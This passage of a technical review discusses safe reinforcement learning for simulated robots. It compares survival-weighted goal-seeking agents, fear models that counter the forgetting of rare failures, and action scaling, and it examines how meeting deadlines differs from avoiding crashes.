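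An on-policy agent also discards its experience after each update. Ray and colleagues point out that such agents must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They considered agents with a memory of past experience or a model of the environment more promising for safe exploration.

A count over the first 100 episodes also disadvantages agents that crash quickly. If each episode ends after 10 steps, they get only 1,000 steps of experience, which may be too little for any neural network to learn from. The count favours a fixed controller, which needs no experience.

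### Reaching the goal and surviving

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of goal-seeking agent on 12 simulated tasks in *Arrive and Survive*, and found that a single yes-or-no failure signal can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Falling or entering a hazardous area counted as failure and ended the episode. Reaching the 1,000-step limit did not count as failure.

Both kinds of agent learn from hindsight. If a robot passes through a place later in a run, its earlier actions become an example of how to reach that place. The existing method, Scaling-CRL, picks these examples from the steps before a failure but does not account for how many of those steps there were, so a run that soon ends in a fall carries as much weight as a long, stable one.

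Li and colleagues call the missing quantity survival mass. It is the chance that a randomly chosen future step comes before failure, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. For a run with $L$ steps left before failure, it is

$$\hat Z = 1 - \gamma^{L}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run should have a weight of 0.096 if the robot falls after 10 steps and 0.951 if it falls after 300. Scaling-CRL treats the two runs equally, which gives the short one about ten times the relative weight it should have. Early in training, most runs are short and end in a fall, so the agent can get stuck learning from them. It can also learn to rush to the goal and fall over on arrival.

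The modified method, Safe-CRL, weights each example by its survival mass. It also trains a small network to predict survival mass from the current state and action, and adds the logarithm of this prediction to the score the agent uses to choose actions. In a test with smaller networks, a humanoid robot spent an average of 13.8 steps at the goal with neither change, 28.3 with only the weighting, 288.7 with only the added term and 297.0 with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from accounting for survival when choosing actions.

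Safe-CRL had a higher average survival time and more time at the goal in all 12 tasks, although the gain in time at the goal was small in three. In the humanoid tasks, Scaling-CRL's survival time stayed low throughout training. The table gives final results for six tasks, with Scaling-CRL first and Safe-CRL second in each cell:

| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
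|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 / 266 | 146 / 386 | 60.9% / 78.5% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.6 / 200 | 130 / 374 | 5.6% / 31.9% |
| Humanoid, large area with pitfalls | 8 / 474 | 112 / 647 | 30.8% / 66.7% |
| Ant, open ground | 277 / 684 | 422 / 911 | 87.2% / 81.0% |
| Ant, cross-shaped maze | 216 / 314 | 426 / 785 | 56.1% / 46.0% |
| Ant, large area with pitfalls | 117 / 452 | 295 / 821 | 72.9% / 62.7% |

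The last column matters most for deadlines. In five of the six tasks with Ant, the four-legged robot, Safe-CRL reached the goal less often than Scaling-CRL, even though it survived much longer. If failure had meant not reaching the goal within 1,000 steps, whatever the reason, the safer agent would have failed more often in those tasks. In the cross-shaped maze, its failure rate would have been 54.0% instead of 43.9%. Li and colleagues observed agents taking detours and slowing down between hazards, which may explain part of the difference. They note that their method does not improve exploration, so some goals remain hard to reach.

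The humanoid results were the opposite because falls were the main obstacle to arriving. An agent that stays upright for 112 steps on average has little time to get anywhere. Whether caution about falls makes a robot more or less punctual therefore depends on how it currently fails.

Safe-CRL would need changes to prevent timeouts, because its survival network treats a run that reaches the time limit as a success. Relabelling timeouts as failures would help only a little. A run that misses a 300-step deadline still lasts all 300 steps, so its first step would have a survival mass of 0.951. That value would fall sharply only near the end of the run, long after the robot had wasted the time.

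### Forgetting rare failures

An agent that has learned to avoid a failure stops collecting examples of it, so failures make up a shrinking share of its training data. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) found that deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the return from each action, may then forget the danger and fail again. This happens because each update to the network can change its estimates for states that no longer appear in the data. An agent that stores a separate number for every state and action does not have this problem.

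Lipton and colleagues built a simple game in which a player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward higher up and falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and step back whenever the player goes higher. A DQN quickly learned something close to this policy, but later alternated between it and always climbing. It kept falling at a constant rate however long training lasted. An on-policy version of the algorithm had the same problem, and replaying past failures more often did not solve it.

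Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. If the agent moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the target for its value estimate becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return, $F(s')$ is the fear model's estimate of danger and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The fear model keeps its own store of dangerous and safe states and trains on equal numbers of each, so the dangerous examples do not disappear as the agent improves. Equal numbers also mean that the model will tend to overestimate the probability of a rare catastrophe.

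In the hill game, every agent with the fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts. When balancing a pole on a cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful agents with a fear model failed a few hundred times. The results on Atari video games were less clear. In one game, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

The fear model's results depended on how far ahead it looked. In unsuccessful cart runs, it predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues got better results by labelling the last 20 states before each failure as dangerous. A deadline can require the model to look much further ahead. The delivery robot chooses its route at step 0, so labelling only the last five steps of a late journey would not affect that choice. Labelling every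 step would mark the starting point as dangerous, even though every punctual journey also begins there.

The later results from Eckel and colleagues are consistent with forgetting but do not test it. In their two-dimensional task, the off-policy agents stored only the latest 50,000 of a million steps, so they had discarded their early experience long before training ended. Some still had long violations in the last third of training. But these agents had never stopped entering the forbidden zone, so the steps they stored probably still included many unsafe examples. Eckel and colleagues attribute the violations to continued exploration.

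### What a deadline changes

The effects of a deadline on training must mostly be inferred, because nearly all of these experiments used state-based failures. One difference from state-based failures appears at the start of training, when an untrained robot may go for some time without crashing but misses every deadline until it first reaches the goal in time.

Suppose a robot in a long corridor is eight cells from its goal and steps forward or back at random. With a limit of 10 steps, it arrives in time in 1.2% of episodes, so it fails about 84 times on average before its first success. With a limit of 20 steps, it arrives in time in 7.8% of episodes and fails about 12 times first. A safe agent that starts with the same random policy does no better. If every episode fails, the failure signal is always the same, so it doesn't show which actions were better. A reward for progress can help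 either agent at this stage, and so can a controller that already reaches the goal. RL-AR succeeded on Acrobot from its first episode because it had such a controller.

Missed deadlines also take up more of the training data than crashes do. Suppose 20% of episodes fail. The table compares a task in which successful episodes last 50 steps and failures run to a 300-step limit with one in which successful episodes last 300 steps and crashes happen at step 50:

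| Failure | Steps from failed episodes | Steps from successful episodes | Share from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 60% |
| Crash | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.8 × 300 = 240 | 4% |

If 1% of episodes fail, the shares are 5.7% for missed deadlines and 0.2% for crashes. An agent might therefore forget missed deadlines more slowly than crashes. But most of the extra data would be aimless wandering, and the decision that made the robot late could be one step among 300. The difference also shrinks if successful journeys use most of the time allowed.

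When finishing sooner improves both return and safety, as it did on Acrobot, safe and return-maximising agents have less reason to differ. A return-maximising agent that loses a point per step, or discounts a reward for reaching the goal, has an incentive to finish sooner even without a penalty for missing the time limit.

By contrast, methods for preventing state-based failures often slow the agent down. Dawood and colleagues trained simulated robots to stay below a speed limit by multiplying each part of the agent's action by a factor between 0 and 1. Total cost during training was up to 126 times lower than with rival safe methods. The method assumes that doing nothing is safer than acting forcefully, which is false if the robot has a deadline.

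Their training objective can be used to estimate the effect. If predicted cost rises in proportion to the size of the action, with slope $k$, the scaling factor $\rho$ minimises

$$\beta k \rho - \lambda \ln \rho, \quad \text{so that} \quad \rho = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{\beta k}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of avoiding cost and $\lambda$ sets the importance of preserving the agent's action. Suppose the robot's speed is proportional to the size of its action. The delivery robot is then late even on the direct route whenever $\rho$ is below 0.8. If $\beta k$ is twice $\lambda$, the robot moves at half speed and arrives at step 16.

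Even when speed is the only aim, the policy that is fastest on average may not be the most likely to meet a deadline. Suppose one route takes 5 steps with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, while another always takes 8. The first averages 6.4 steps, so an agent that loses a point per step prefers it and misses a 10-step deadline one time in five. A safe agent would take the 8-step route and never be late. To make the return-maximising agent do the same, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 8 points for each late arrival.
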